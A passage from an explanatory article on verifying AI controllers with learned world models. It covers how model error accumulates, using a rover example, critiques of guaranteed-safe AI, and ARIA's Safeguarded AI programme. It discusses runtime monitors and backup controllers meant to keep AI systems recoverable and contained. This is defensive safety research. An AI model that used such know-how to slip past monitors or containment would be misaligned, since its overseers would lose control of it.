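The error also affects the trip out. If the rover has no position sensor and relies on the model, its estimate after 10 seconds will be x = 10 with b = 10, just enough to return. It may actually be at x = 11, where a return at speed 0.9 would take 12.2 units. A rover that may go out at 1.1 and come back at 0.9 has to turn round within 9 seconds to be sure of returning.

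More generally, let e be the largest error the model makes in one step, and suppose that one step of the model multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. After k steps, the prediction is wrong by at most

> e(1 + L + L² + … + L<sup>k−1</sup>).

For the rover, e is 0.1 and L is 1, so the error after 10 seconds is at most 1 unit. If L were 1.02, the bound after 238 steps would be about 5,500 times e. A verifier can shrink R by the error bound and require the predicted path to end inside the smaller set. If the bound is larger than R, no state will pass.

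Developers rarely know the worst-case error e. Geng and colleagues compared real and predicted runs from 20 starting states. The average difference was between 0.07% and 0.8% of the range of the state variables on three tasks, and 4.45% on a braking task. These averages are encouraging, but a proof requires the maximum error over all relevant states. Akinwande and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee relating their model to the camera it replaces. The model's training and test images both came from a simulator.

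Accurate images don't guarantee accurate predicted runs either. For a task in which a car has to climb a hill, Geng and colleagues trained a model with an added penalty for images that led the controller to choose the wrong action. The average difference between real and predicted runs fell from 3.05% to 0.07%, although the images became slightly less accurate. But a model trained this way is tuned to one controller. A backup controller may respond to other parts of the image, so engineers would have to measure the error again for that controller.

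Learned models are also likely to be least accurate near traps. Operators try not to lose rovers, so the training data contain few examples of getting stuck. Random predictions can also make a check of EF R pass when it should fail. DreamerV3 describes part of each latent state with categories and gives every category at least a small probability. A verifier that counted every transition with a positive probability would find ways back that exist only because of this design. To avoid this, it would have to require a minimum probability of return, or a policy that works for every outcome that is plausible under the model.

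Some methods build the learned model's error into the model they check. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) compresses a system into a smaller latent space and learns its dynamics with Gaussian processes, which also estimate how uncertain their predictions are. It then builds a finite model in which a state can have several possible successors. A recovery policy that works for all of them does not depend on predicting which one will occur. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* cites work on learning world models whose abstraction error can be measured.

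Rounding adds another small error, because many verifiers model exact real arithmetic while a deployed network rounds its results. The organisers of the neural-network competition note that a borderline counterexample may be valid on one machine but not on another.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that useful models of the world are too complex to build, let alone verify. A proof about a model of a virus, for example, would have to account for how the virus affects the human body. In 2022, researchers simulated a minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells. Critics also point to the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified properties of its onboard software but did not prove anything about the physical landing.

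*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that a proof applies only to a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound, not exact. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. A model can also leave out detail. For example, the developers of a table-tennis robot represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This simplification had no certified error bound, so the example shows that a simple model can be useful but doesn't show that it is sound.

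The reply also distinguishes several grades of assurance. A verifier might prove that something never happens, or that its probability is at most 1%. A weaker proof might show only that an estimate approaches the right value as the computation continues. Critics who reject claims of zero risk may have less reason to reject a bound of 1%, though that bound still depends on the model.

Critics also doubt that proofs covering only a short period would be useful. The response calls it an open question over how long a period a verifier can show that a policy is safe or recoverable, but it proposes using short proofs in a form of runtime assurance. Before the advanced controller takes each action, the verifier checks only that the backup controller could still recover after the next few steps.

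For the rover, this means checking that b ≥ x/0.9 after the next move, which is easy. A sound over-approximation cannot prove that a way back exists, but the proposal also solves this problem by fixing the backup controller. The claim is then about all of the controller's runs, and over-approximation is sound for such claims.

But someone still has to prove once that the backup controller can bring the system all the way back to an acceptable state, using a sound model of everything that could happen on the way. Engineers can do this for a rover and perhaps for an aircraft. For an AI system that influences markets or public opinion, no backup controller is known to restore an acceptable state, and checking more often would not provide one.

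The response suggests, as further protection, a runtime monitor that compares observations with predictions and switches to a cautious policy when they disagree. This works only if the alarm comes while the system is still in its real recovery region. For example, the alarm comes too late if a rover discovers its true speed on the way home from x = 10 with b = 10.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

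The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which published its original thesis in early 2024. The programme's Technical Area 1 develops mathematical languages and tools for models and proofs. Technical Area 2 was to develop the machine learning needed to use them.

On 28 November, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped choosing a team for the second phase of Technical Area 2 because it now expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. It based this expectation on the progress of the last four or five leading models. The large Lean proofs that AI agents wrote in 2026 support the expectation for mathematics, and there is some evidence for verification tools too. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck, which was created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second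 in the neural-network competition, with 3,108 instances decided and no incorrect results.

Ammann, the programme's new director, sets out the second version of the thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. Faster proof writing does not reduce model error, but ARIA's choice of applications avoids much of that problem. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and that the expanded Technical Area 1 will turn the tools into open infrastructure.

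The agency is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announcement, the projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Source code and circuit designs already describe these systems precisely, so a verifier does not have to learn their dynamics from images. It could check, for example, that a system can always restore its last backup. The proof would still depend on assumptions about hardware faults and the system's users.
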